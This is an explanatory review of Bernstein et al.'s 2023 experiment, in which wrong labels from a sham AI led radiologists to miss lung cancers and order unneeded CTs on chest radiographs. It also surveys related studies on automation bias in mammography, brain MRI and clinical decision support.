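# Bernstein et al. (2023): how wrong AI results changed radiologists' readings of chest radiographs

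## The question and the design of the experiment

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), published in European Radiology, reports an experiment at Brown University that it describes as a pilot study. Radiologists made more errors when they saw a wrong result from what they believed was an AI program than when they read the same chest X-rays without AI. They missed up to a third of certain cancers after seeing a wrong result, compared with about 3% without AI. Their error rates also varied with whether they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file and whether a box marked the suspicious region.

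### Chest radiographs and follow-up CT

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, flattens the chest into a single image. Air-filled lung looks dark, while bone, heart and blood vessels look pale, so a tumor in the lung usually appears as a pale spot. Radiologists call a small spot a nodule and one wider than three centimeters a mass. Structures at different depths overlap in the image, so a rib can hide a nodule, and two crossing vessels can look like a nodule.

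Computed tomography (CT) avoids most of this overlap by building cross-sections of the chest. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı et al., 2026) compared radiographs with CT scans of the same patients. Of the 783 nodules on CT, 588 were not visible on the radiograph, mostly because they were too small. Many small nodules are harmless. But *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman et al., 2026) cites an official English warning that up to 20% of lung cancers do not show on a chest radiograph either.

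Radiography is still the usual first test for possible symptoms of lung cancer, because it is cheap, widely available and involves little radiation. If the radiograph looks suspicious, the patient has a CT, which can show whether there is a real lesion, and then a biopsy to determine whether it is cancer. England's national pathway allows at most 72 hours between the suspicious radiograph and the CT (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*).

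The radiologist's practical decision is whether to recommend a CT, and Bernstein and colleagues defined errors by that decision. They counted a false negative when the radiologist recommended no CT for a patient with lung cancer, and a false positive when the radiologist recommended one for a patient whose earlier CT had shown no nodule or mass. A false negative can do much more harm, because a missed cancer may grow for months before anyone looks again, whereas an unneeded scan brings some radiation and worry.

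AI programs make both errors too. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial program, approved for sale in Europe, on radiographs from 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria and checked its output against CT. At the manufacturer's default setting, the program missed the nodule or mass in 21 of the 91 examinations where one was visible. It also raised a false alarm in 91 of the 849 examinations without one, so more than half of its nodule alarms were wrong. All these patients had needed a CT for clinical reasons, and the rates could differ in a healthier population. Even so, radiologists who use such software will routinely see wrong results. Bernstein and colleagues wanted to know whether these results cause radiologists to misread images they would have read correctly alone.

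### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the mistakes it causes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite information against it, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. An unnecessary CT after a false alarm is an error of commission. A cancer overlooked after the AI result "Normal" is closer to an error of omission, but the fit is loose because the radiologists at Brown received an explicit wrong answer rather than no prompt.

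Anchoring means sticking to the first suggestion, which need not come from a machine. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a patient with a history of a benign breast cyst. The radiologist sees a similar mass in the same place and calls it the same cyst, although it has grown and its margins have become irregular. Their example of automation bias is a radiologist in a busy screening session who signs off a mammogram as negative because the AI marked nothing on it.

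An AI result that arrives before the radiologist has formed an opinion can produce both anchoring, which depends on timing, and automation bias, which depends on the source. The Brown experiment cannot separate the two. That would have required attributing the same wrong label to a human colleague in some sessions, or holding the label back until the radiologist had answered. Accounts of the study therefore use the terms loosely. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* called the result automation bias and quoted a co-author, Grayson Baird, on anchoring, while the paper itself refers to "appeal to authority." Automation bias is the more natural name, because the radiologists believed that the label came from a program and had heard how accurate the program was.

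### The images and the readers

Michael Atalay, a thoracic radiologist, chose 90 frontal chest radiographs from the group's imaging database, each from a different patient imaged between 2013 and 2016. Forty-five of the patients had lung cancer confirmed by biopsy, and a CT within two weeks of the radiograph had shown a single dominant nodule or mass in each of them. Atalay left out patients whose radiographs could show other conspicuous abnormalities. For the other 45 patients, a CT within two weeks had shown no nodule or mass. These tests established the correct answer for every image more reliably than a second radiologist's opinion would have.

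Cancer is far less common in ordinary practice than in a set where half the patients have it. In the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, lung cancer was found after 0.6% of chest radiographs requested by family doctors in England. Researchers enrich their image sets with cancers because a realistic set would need thousands of radiographs to include a few dozen.

Six radiologists, with 1, 3, 5, 6, 12 and 14 years of experience, read the images. They were a convenience sample from a single site, and all six are listed as co-authors of the paper. They were colleagues of the experimenters, but the researchers explained the deception to them only after the last session. One radiologist did not fully believe the cover story, suspected that the experimenter might be interested in the radiologists' own behavior, and had not noticed the instruction about saved and deleted results. Bernstein and colleagues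 excluded this reader, so every figure they report comes from the other five.

### Four readings of the same images

Each radiologist read all 90 radiographs four times between September 2020 and January 2022, under four conditions.

| Session | Condition | AI label on the image | What the radiologist heard about the AI result | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | None | Nothing | No |
| 2 or 3 | Keep | "Normal" or "Abnormal" | It stays in the patient's file | No |
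| 2 or 3 | Delete | "Normal" or "Abnormal" | It disappears after each reading | No |
| 4 | Keep with box | "Normal" or "Abnormal" | It stays in the patient's file | Yes, if "Abnormal" |

Sessions were at least a month apart, with an average gap of about 114 days, which makes it less likely that a radiologist recognized individual images. The No AI session always came first so that no AI result could influence the readers' baseline performance on the same cases. The Keep with box session always came last because a box shows the location of the suspected tumor, and a reader might have remembered it in a later session. The order of the Keep and Delete sessions varied. Of the five readers included in the analysis, three did Keep before Delete and two did Delete before Keep.

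The fixed positions are a limitation because the first and last sessions differ from the middle two in how much practice the readers had had, as well as in the AI. No condition combined a box with a deleted result, so the experiment shows the effect of a box only for results that the readers believed would be saved.

In each session, the radiologist sat in a clinical reading room with standard monitors, and Michael Bernstein, the first author, joined by video call because of the pandemic. Images came up one at a time without any patient history. In the three AI sessions, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the top right corner, and Bernstein also read the result aloud. The radiologist then said whether to recommend a follow-up CT and how confident he or she was on a scale from 1 to 5. Bernstein wrote the answers down without knowing which patients had cancer. Nobody asked the radiologists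 to point to the lesion, so a correct "yes" could have been based on the wrong spot, although each cancer patient had only one lesion.

Keep and Delete differed only in what Bernstein told the radiologist, and the paper's supplement gives the script. In the Delete session, he said that the AI feedback was only an aid, that the company erased it once each image had been read, and that in clinical use it would not stay in the patient's file. In the two Keep sessions, he said that the company kept the feedback, that in clinical use it would go into the patient's file, and that the researchers would therefore keep the radiologist's responses along with it. The printed Delete script does not mention the radiologist's responses, so Keep differed from Delete in two ways: radiologists were told that the AI result was saved, and they were explicitly reminded that their own answers would be on record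 next to it. For several images in each session, Bernstein also added when reading out the label that the result was in the patient's file or that it would not be saved there.

Each box covered between a sixth and a quarter of one lung. When the AI "found" a cancer, the box enclosed the tumor. For false alarms, Atalay placed the box where crowded vessels or overlapping shadows could look abnormal. Images labeled "Normal" had no box, so the cancers that the AI "missed" looked identical in all three AI sessions.

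### The cover story and the fake AI

The radiologists believed that they were helping to evaluate several AI programs for chest radiography, a new one in each AI session, and that their first session served as a control. They thought they were looking for lung lesions in general, but lung cancer was the only disease in the set. Bernstein told them that the patients were outpatient smokers aged 55 to 75 and that the set contained more disease than usual, but not how much more. To make them try hard, he also said that he and Atalay, a vice chair of research, would compare their performance with that of the other radiologists. No such comparison took place, but the radiologists did see a sample evaluation sheet with wrong answers in red. The sheet had a column for AI results, which was filled in for the Keep sessions and read "not recorded" in every row for the Delete session.

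The experiment used a sham AI, meaning that Atalay, rather than a program, decided what the "AI" would answer for each radiograph. A real program might have made very few errors, and mostly on images that radiologists also find difficult. The sham let the researchers choose the number of errors and the images they appeared on, and repeat exactly the same answers in all three AI sessions. A change in the readers' decisions between Keep and Delete therefore could not come from a change in the AI's answers. The sham required deceiving the radiologists, because readers who knew that someone had planted wrong answers would look for them, and the experiment would then measure their suspicion.

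Atalay made the "AI" wrong on 12 images. He first looked for images that the radiologists as a group had read more accurately in the session without AI, because the aim was to show that a wrong result could mislead a radiologist who had been right. From these he chose four cancers with small or subtle nodules that a program might plausibly miss, and eight healthy chests with vessel crowding or overlapping shadows that a program might plausibly flag. The readings without AI therefore helped to select these images and later served as the baseline for them.

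The accuracy of the sham follows from these numbers. It missed 4 of 45 cancers, which gives a sensitivity (the share of cancers it caught) of 41/45, or 91%. It raised 8 false alarms in 45 healthy patients, which gives a specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared) of 37/45, or 82%. The paper sums this up as a ROC-AUC of 0.87. That measure is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen cancer patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sham ranks such a pair correctly when it labels the cancer "Abnormal" and the healthy chest "Normal," which happens in 41/45 × 37/45, or 74.9%, of pairs. It gives both patients the same label in another 23.5%. Half of 23.5 added to 74.9 makes 86.7%. For any test with only two possible answers this comes to the same thing as averaging sensitivity and specificity:

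(41/45 + 37/45) / 2 = 78/90 ≈ 0.87

Before each AI session, Bernstein et al. told the readers that the program's ROC-AUC was above 0.85, which was true of the sham AI. The figure was also believable given the results for a commercial program that Basar and colleagues tested. That program caught 77% of visible nodules and masses and correctly cleared 89% of the examinations without one, an average of 83%, though on a different and more varied set of patients.

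### The hypotheses

Bernstein and colleagues set out seven predictions:

1. A wrong "Normal" on a cancer patient increases false negatives.
2. That increase is larger when radiologists believe the AI result goes into the patient's record.
3. A wrong "Abnormal" on a healthy patient increases false positives.
4. That increase, too, is larger when they believe the result goes into the record.
5. A box around the suspicious region reduces both kinds of added error.
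6. AI raises the radiologists' confidence.
7. A box raises it further.

The second and fourth came from a suspicion that a radiologist may find it safer, for liability reasons, to agree with an AI result that a lawyer could later find in the file.

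## What happened when the AI was wrong, and how strong the result is

On the 12 images with a wrong label, the radiologists made more errors in all three AI sessions than when they read alone. The increase was large for both missed cancers and unneeded CTs.

| Condition | False negatives (4 cancers labeled "Normal") | p against No AI | False positives (8 healthy chests labeled "Abnormal") | p against No AI |
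|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) | |
| Keep | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 0.006 | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) | 0.01 |
| Delete | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 0.009 | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) | 0.008 |
| Keep with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 0.02 | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) | 0.052 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which give a plausible range for the true rate. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI result had no effect. Bernstein and colleagues set the threshold for statistical significance at 0.05 in advance.

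The AI was right on the other 78 images, and there the radiologists did better with it than without it. In the supplement, Bernstein and colleagues give the share of correct decisions on these images. Turned into error rates, their figures are:

| Condition | Cancers missed (41 labeled "Abnormal") | p against No AI | Unneeded CTs (37 healthy chests labeled "Normal") | p against No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
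| No AI | 11.7% | | 22.7% | |
| Keep | 4.9% | <0.001 | 10.3% | 0.01 |
| Delete | 5.3% | 0.04 | 9.3% | 0.003 |
| Keep with box | 2.2% | <0.001 | 9.3% | 0.008 |

Adding the two tables together gives a rough total for the whole set. A radiologist reading alone would miss about 4.9 of the 45 cancers, compared with 3.3 in Keep, 3.2 in Delete and 1.7 in Keep with box. Unneeded CTs would fall from about 12.5 in 45 healthy patients to between 9.9 and 10.7. So readers made fewer errors overall with the fake AI, even though it was wrong on 12 of the 90 images. Some of that improvement may come from practice, since the session without AI always came first. An AI that was wrong more often could also lead readers to make more errors than they would alone.

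The radiologists' confidence changed little when the AI was wrong. On the four cancers with a wrong "Normal," their average rating was 4.3 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 in both Keep sessions. It rose to 4.6 in Delete, the only significant change on the 12 images the AI got wrong. On the eight false alarms, it stayed between 3.8 and 4.0 throughout. The clearest increase came where the AI correctly called a healthy chest "Normal," from about 4.3 to between 4.6 and 4.7. The radiologists missed many more cancers after a wrong label but felt at least as sure of their answers, so looking for low confidence ratings would not have found the images that needed a second look.

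### Five readers and 12 images

Each condition had 20 readings of cancers (five radiologists reading four cases) and 40 of false alarms (five reading eight), which are very small numbers for percentages with a decimal point. The 2.7% in the first table would be about half a reading out of 20. It need not match a whole number of readings because the percentages are estimates from a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that allows for similarity between readings by the same person. In approximate counts, the radiologists missed a cancer in at most one of the 20 readings without AI, about seven in Keep, five in Delete and four in Keep with box. Unneeded CTs on the eight healthy chests rose from about 21 in 40 readings without AI to between 32 and 34 with it.

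Each of the five radiologists supplied four of the 20 cancer readings. A single reader who accepted every wrong "Normal" would therefore produce a miss rate of 20% even if the other four ignored the AI. Bernstein and colleagues report no results for individual readers, so the averages could reflect a tendency that all five shared or a strong tendency in one or two.

The study also used few images. Four small nodules cannot represent all the cancers that a program might miss, and the paper does not specify whether the statistical model treated the images as a sample from a larger population, as it did the readers. If it did not, the p-values support a conclusion about these 12 radiographs more than about wrong AI results in general. The paper also does not describe any adjustment for the number of comparisons. If the p-values are unadjusted, a strict correction for the six comparisons with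 No AI would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. Most of the six would miss that threshold, several of them narrowly.

### Regression to the mean

Atalay picked the 12 images partly by how well the group had read them without AI, and the same readings served as the baseline. This is a further problem, mainly for the cancers, because every reading involves some luck. A radiologist may notice a faint nodule one day and miss it another. If a researcher picks images that a group read well, the group will usually read them somewhat worse next time, with or without AI. This regression to the mean would make the 2.7% too low and the rise after a wrong label too large.

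The study had no second session without AI, which would have measured the problem directly. The other 41 cancers offer a rough guide. The radiologists missed 11.7% of those when reading alone. If the four selected cancers had the same true miss rate, the rise in Keep would be about 21 percentage points instead of 30. Atalay also looked for small or subtle nodules, so the true miss rate for the four may be higher. If it were around 20%, the rise in the Keep with box session would disappear.

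Comparing the images that got wrong AI labels with the rest can test whether luck could explain the whole result. Regression to the mean brings unusually good and bad results closer to the average, so two groups of images that start far apart should move closer together. Instead, the two groups of healthy chests moved further apart. Without AI, readers recommended unneeded CTs 51.4% of the time for the eight that would get a false alarm and 22.7% of the time for the other 37. With AI, the first figure rose above 80% and the second fell to about 10%. Practice does not explain this either, because it should have reduced errors in both groups.

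The four cancers were easier to detect than the other 41 at first, but much harder later. Regression to the mean could explain this reversal on its own only if these four were inherently much harder to see and the readers were lucky with nearly all of them the first time. That is possible with 20 readings of deliberately subtle nodules, but unlikely. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain for both kinds of error, but the size of the increase in missed cancers is uncertain.

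### Discrepancies between the abstract and the results

In the abstract, Bernstein and colleagues write that errors were higher in all three AI conditions than without AI, with every p-value below 0.05. In the results section, however, they report a p-value of 0.052 for false positives in Keep with box and say it did not quite reach significance. This discrepancy matters little, because Delete had the same estimated rate of 80.5% with a p-value of 0.008, and the difference between 0.049 and 0.052 is unimportant.

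The other discrepancy concerns the paper's practical advice. One of the key points under the abstract is that both false negatives and false positives decreased when the AI outlined the suspicious region, but only the decrease in false negatives was significant. False positives went from 86.0% in Keep to 80.5% with a box, a difference of about two readings out of 40 (p = 0.19). Bernstein and colleagues accurately call this a non-significant trend in their discussion, but a reader who stops at the key points will think the experiment showed that a box reduces false positives.

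### Whether the box helped

The false negative rate fell from 33.0% in Keep to 20.7% in Keep with box (p = 0.04), a difference of two or three readings out of 20. This is odd because these cancers were labeled "Normal" and had no box in either session. If the box helped, it did so by appearing on other images.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the box saved effort by showing radiologists where to look, which left them more attention for images without a box. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice or familiarity with the radiographs could also have helped the readers find a faint nodule, and the data cannot separate either from the effect of the box. A greater willingness to order scans is a less likely explanation, because unneeded CTs did not increase.

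Eye tracking can test the effort-saving idea more directly. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs twice, once with boxes marking suspicious regions and once without, while a camera tracked their gaze. (CAD, computer-aided detection, is the older name for software that marks such regions.) The researchers arranged the boxes so that 80% of the lesions had one and 80% of the healthy images had none. On images with a correct box, the radiologists' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner. The radiologists then kept looking, and reading took 4.9 seconds longer on average. The share of the lung that their gaze covered rose by 10.5 percentage points.

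The first half of the explanation requires less searching with boxes, but the radiologists searched more in the session with boxes. That session always came first, after only ten practice images, so they may have been slower because they were still getting used to the task. The main analysis also covers only correct boxes on real lesions, whereas the cancers at issue in the Brown study had no box.

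In a preprint with the same title, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) include an appendix on the other images, which gives some figures for unmarked cancers. Its two session labels appear to be swapped, because the values for correctly boxed lesions match the main results in reverse. With the labels corrected, all three radiologists also searched more of the lung on the 12 cancers that had no box anywhere. Median coverage rose from 78% to 86% for one reader, from 41% to 62% for another and from 67% to 69% for the third.

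The extra searching of unmarked images fits the second half of the explanation, but a slow first session would also produce more searching, on marked and unmarked images alike. Extra searching could be useful. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of eye-tracking research on lung cancer detection, found a strong association between searching more of the image and finding the lesion. But the radiologists did not find more of the 12 cancers overall in the session with boxes. By Matsumoto and colleagues' accuracy figures, the three readers together found 17 of a possible 36 with boxes and 20 without. Two of them found one and two more with boxes, while the third found only two with boxes and eight without.

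Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found a different search pattern in mammography. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, they tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women. With AI support, the radiologists looked longer at the lesion and covered less of the rest of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%), in about the same total time. This is closer to the reduction in effort that Bernstein and colleagues had in mind, but we can't tell from the average whether readers redirected that effort to images without a mark.

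In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers moved their eyes to new points slightly less often when the AI had failed to mark a cancer than when they read the same images without AI, and they detected fewer of these cancers. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports a related experiment in which people missed fewer targets when they searched an image before seeing the computer's marks than when the marks were there from the start. Both results fit better with marks replacing some of a reader's own search than with marks freeing attention for it.

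None of these studies compares a plain label with a label plus a location (Keep against Keep with box). Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) come close in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They randomly assigned 113 American radiologists to see either an AI score for each of 50 chest radiographs or the same score with a heatmap, a colored overlay on the areas that most influenced the score. Each radiologist saw only one version, so there can be no order effect. Radiologists with the heatmap followed correct AI results 82.1% of the time, against 72.4% for those without it, and overruled wrong results 50.8% of the time, against 57.7%. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five images, and a heatmap differs from a box that appears only on "Abnormal" images. The comparison for wrong results is therefore only weak evidence against the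 idea that showing a location protects radiologists from the AI's errors.

The better-supported benefit of the box in the Brown study is that readers missed fewer of the cancers the AI had correctly found. They missed 2.2% with a box, compared with 4.9% in Keep (p < 0.001). The box condition came last, so this difference also includes any effect of order.

### Whether the effect would be larger in practice

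Bernstein and colleagues argue that their experiment probably understates how much wrong AI results mislead radiologists. They gave wrong labels to images that the radiologists tended to read correctly, and a reader who can see the right answer should be harder to mislead. Real programs will more often be wrong on ambiguous images. Bernstein told The Brown Daily Herald that radiologists would probably be easier to mislead on those, and that finding the effect in clearer cases too was unexpected.

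The four cancers were fairly easy to see, since radiologists reading alone missed them only 2.7% of the time. On the eight healthy chests that the AI wrongly flagged, radiologists reading alone were wrong about half the time, more than twice as often as on the other healthy chests. The features that made these false alarms believable evidently also misled radiologists who had no AI result. The experiment therefore already used ambiguous images for false positives, so ambiguity is no reason to assume that the effect would be larger in practice.

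The false alarms do lend some support to the underlying idea. In Keep, the share of correct decisions fell from 48.6% to 14.0% on the eight healthy chests, a loss of about seven in ten, and from 97.3% to 67.0% on the four cancers, a loss of about three in ten. The wrong label reversed a far larger share of correct decisions on the healthy chests, which were the harder images. But the wrong label was also "Abnormal" for the healthy chests and "Normal" for the cancers. Ordering an unnecessary scan is a cautious mistake, and a radiologist may accept a doubtful "Abnormal" more readily than a doubtful "Normal" for that reason alone.

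Other differences from ordinary work could make the effect larger or smaller. Half the patients in the set had cancer, and the readers knew that the set contained more disease than usual. *The message matters*, a study of computer marks in visual search, cites many experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and evidence of the same pattern among mammography specialists at work. A radiologist who expects almost every chest to be healthy may therefore miss more cancers even without AI, and may find a wrong "Normal" easier to believe. A wrong "Abnormal" would be more surprising, so the radiologist might be more likely to reject it.

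Bernstein and colleagues also note that the radiologists often read the images on research or administrative days, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. Tired readers might rely on the AI more. But the readers in the study had only a frontal view and no patient history. In a clinic, a lateral (side) view can help show whether a pale spot is a lesion or two overlapping vessels, and a history of coughing blood gives a radiologist a reason to doubt a "Normal" from the AI. With that extra evidence, radiologists might reject more of the AI's mistakes. They might also search more carefully, knowing that a missed cancer could harm a real patient. All five readers came from one site, where they worked with the people running the experiment, so radiologists elsewhere might have trusted the same labels more or less than they did.

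## Other experiments with wrong AI results

Evidence that wrong computer output can mislead radiologists goes back almost two decades before the Brown study, to research on computer-aided detection (CAD). In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) examined how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed. An earlier British trial of a commercial CAD program had included too few such cancers to answer this. Alberdi's team therefore assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The program had missed 20 of the cancers. It put no marks on the images in nine of these cases and marked only the wrong places in the other 11.

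Twenty screening readers read the set with the program's marks and caught 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers with CAD in the earlier trial. To find out whether the software had misled them or the cancers were hard to see, the researchers gave the same images to 19 other readers without CAD. The table shows how often each group made the correct decision.

| Images | With CAD | Without CAD |
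|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers without CAD caught more than twice as many of the unmarked cancers as readers with CAD. But the unmarked cancers were also harder to detect without CAD. Readers with CAD did 60 percentage points worse on them than on correctly marked cancers, and readers without CAD did 44 points worse. Six experienced readers then reviewed the cancers knowing where each one was, and the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram. Readers caught 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

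The researchers planned the second experiment only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. In every row of the table, the readers with CAD called back fewer women for further tests, including women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly. These readers may already have been more reluctant to call women back. The difference was largest for unmarked cancers, but a more reluctant group would also miss more of the hard cancers than the easy ones.

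Alberdi and colleagues think the readers took a lack of marks as reassurance. The program put about two marks on each case on average, and the readers knew from the trial that it caught most cancers, so a mammogram without marks probably belonged to a healthy woman. Readers may have searched such images less carefully, or noticed something doubtful and dismissed it. Few seem to have noticed how often the program failed this time. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial.

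### Dratsch's experiment and the missing baseline

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported a much larger gap. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI program had suggested. The suggestion was correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

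| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years of practice on average. Thomas Dratsch said in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, that he had expected an effect on less experienced readers but was surprised to find one in this group too.

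Bernstein, Atalay and Baird objected to the design in a letter to the journal Radiology in October 2023. The Brown Daily Herald reported that they wanted a comparison with the same radiologists' readings of the same images without AI. Baird told the newspaper that the study "can't show causation, because they forgot to have them read it without AI."

Accuracy can be lower where the AI is wrong simply because those images are harder. Suppose a radiologist reading 40 mammograms alone gets 80% of the 28 clear ones right, but only 25% of the 12 confusing ones. If an AI then gives wrong suggestions on exactly those 12, and the radiologist ignores every suggestion, accuracy will still be 80% where the AI is right and 25% where it is wrong. A reading without AI would show that the AI had no influence, because the radiologist would get 25% of the 12 right both times. Hard images could also produce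 the differences between Dratsch's three groups, since experienced radiologists usually cope better with them.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this experiment the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias and says its within-reader comparison has strong internal validity. But that comparison is between each radiologist's results on 12 images and the same radiologist's results on other images, which was the objection raised in the letter.

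The objection is strongest for real programs, whose mistakes cluster on hard images, as they did in the CAD study. Dratsch and colleagues chose the wrong suggestions themselves, so their 12 images need not have been unusually hard. If they had picked the 12 at random, chance would be an unlikely explanation for gaps of 37 to 60 points. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the other groups did, which also points to real influence. Difficulty alone would make radiologists err more often, but not necessarily in the direction of the suggestion. The wrong suggestions probably did mislead the radiologists, but the size of the effect can't be determined without a baseline.

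### More accurate programs and more changed decisions

Researchers at Seoul National University did record readings without AI, and they used real programs for the same task as the Brown study. According to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents read 120 chest radiographs, half of them from lung cancer patients. The researchers divided the readers into two groups that had performed equally well. In a second session, one group used an accurate program and the other used a weaker version trained on a tenth of the data. The readers did not know there were two programs.

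With the accurate program, readers found 63% of the cancers instead of 53%, and their specificity rose from 88% to 94%. Readers did not improve with the weaker program. They also changed their decisions more often with the accurate program. The lead author, Chang Min Park, concluded that people are more susceptible to an AI that performs well.

This fits a conjecture by Bernstein and colleagues that the more radiologists trust a system, the more its mistakes mislead them. The support is weak, however, because the count of changed decisions includes responses to both correct and wrong suggestions. A more accurate program points out real nodules more often, and a radiologist who looks again may see the nodule and change the decision without trusting the program more. A direct test would compare how often readers followed each program's wrong suggestions. Even if they followed a larger share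 of the more accurate program's errors, that program might do less harm in total because it makes fewer errors. For example, readers who followed half of its 10 errors would make five mistakes, while readers who followed a fifth of another program's 30 errors would make six.

In the Seoul study, too, the AI made more errors on harder radiographs. The accurate program was right on all the easy radiographs, 85% of the intermediate ones and 39% of the hard ones. But the weaker program also missed a visible cancer, a three-centimeter mass. A radiologist with 17 years of experience marked the mass correctly in the first session, then called the same radiograph normal after the weaker program did. This one case doesn't prove that the AI caused the reversal, because people sometimes read the same image differently the second time. Alberdi and colleagues found that about 28% of readers' decisions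 on whether to recall a patient in the British CAD trial differed between their readings with and without CAD, and some of that difference is ordinary inconsistency.

### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, compared readings with and without AI. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed, on 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's arteries. The researchers split the scans into two sets. In each of two sessions, at least four weeks apart, a radiologist read one set with a commercial AI program and the other without it. Because each session included both conditions, practice could not favor one of them as it could in the Brown study.

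Ten of the scans had at least one false alarm. The radiologists rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm), and the three inexperienced readers, residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, changed their ratings most. Of their 30 ratings of the falsely flagged arteries, the number that were 1 fell from 19 without AI to 7 with it. For the three moderately experienced radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14, which was not a significant change, and for the three most experienced it was 19 both times.

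A reader who gives a rating of 2 instead of 1 is expressing only doubt, but that can lead to more tests. The inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms with AI and for 9 without it. The two more experienced groups barely changed their recommendations, though two radiologists said that legal worries would make them follow up an AI finding they doubted.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the program. They found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the drop was not significant with so few scans. Kim and colleagues did not test aneurysms that the AI missed. Such misses could be a greater danger, because many of the radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the program to miss very little and were not very worried about what it might overlook.

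### Wrong advice from people and from AI

Other experiments have tested whether it matters that wrong advice comes from a machine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave clinicians advice written by people and told some of them that it came from an AI. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) report in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* that wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. Bernstein et al. (2023) did not make this comparison, so anchoring on advice from any source may account for part of the effect they found too.

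Radiologists may even judge AI more harshly than they judge each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists in France act as second readers for mammograms from 220 women. They saw boxes drawn by a first reader and could accept, reject or add to them. The researchers randomly assigned whether the first reader was an AI program or one of five radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which. The boxes looked the same whether the AI or a radiologist had drawn them.

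When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a human. This doesn't rule out automation bias, because the second readers never read the mammograms without a first opinion. The AI's errors may still have misled them, but less than human errors did. The AI's errors may also have been easier to recognize. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

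When the researchers told the second readers that the first reader was an AI, the correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. These radiologists had read a summary of how the program commonly fails, whereas the radiologists at Brown had heard only that their program was fairly accurate. Skepticism also led second readers to reject 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Final decisions were less accurate with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a radiologist), mainly because it raised more false alarms.

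### Hiding the wrong outputs

If wrong outputs mislead clinicians, a program could withhold the ones most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 American clinicians who treat patients in hospital for acute respiratory failure. For each written case, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They did three cases alone and then six with AI. About half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to do harm.

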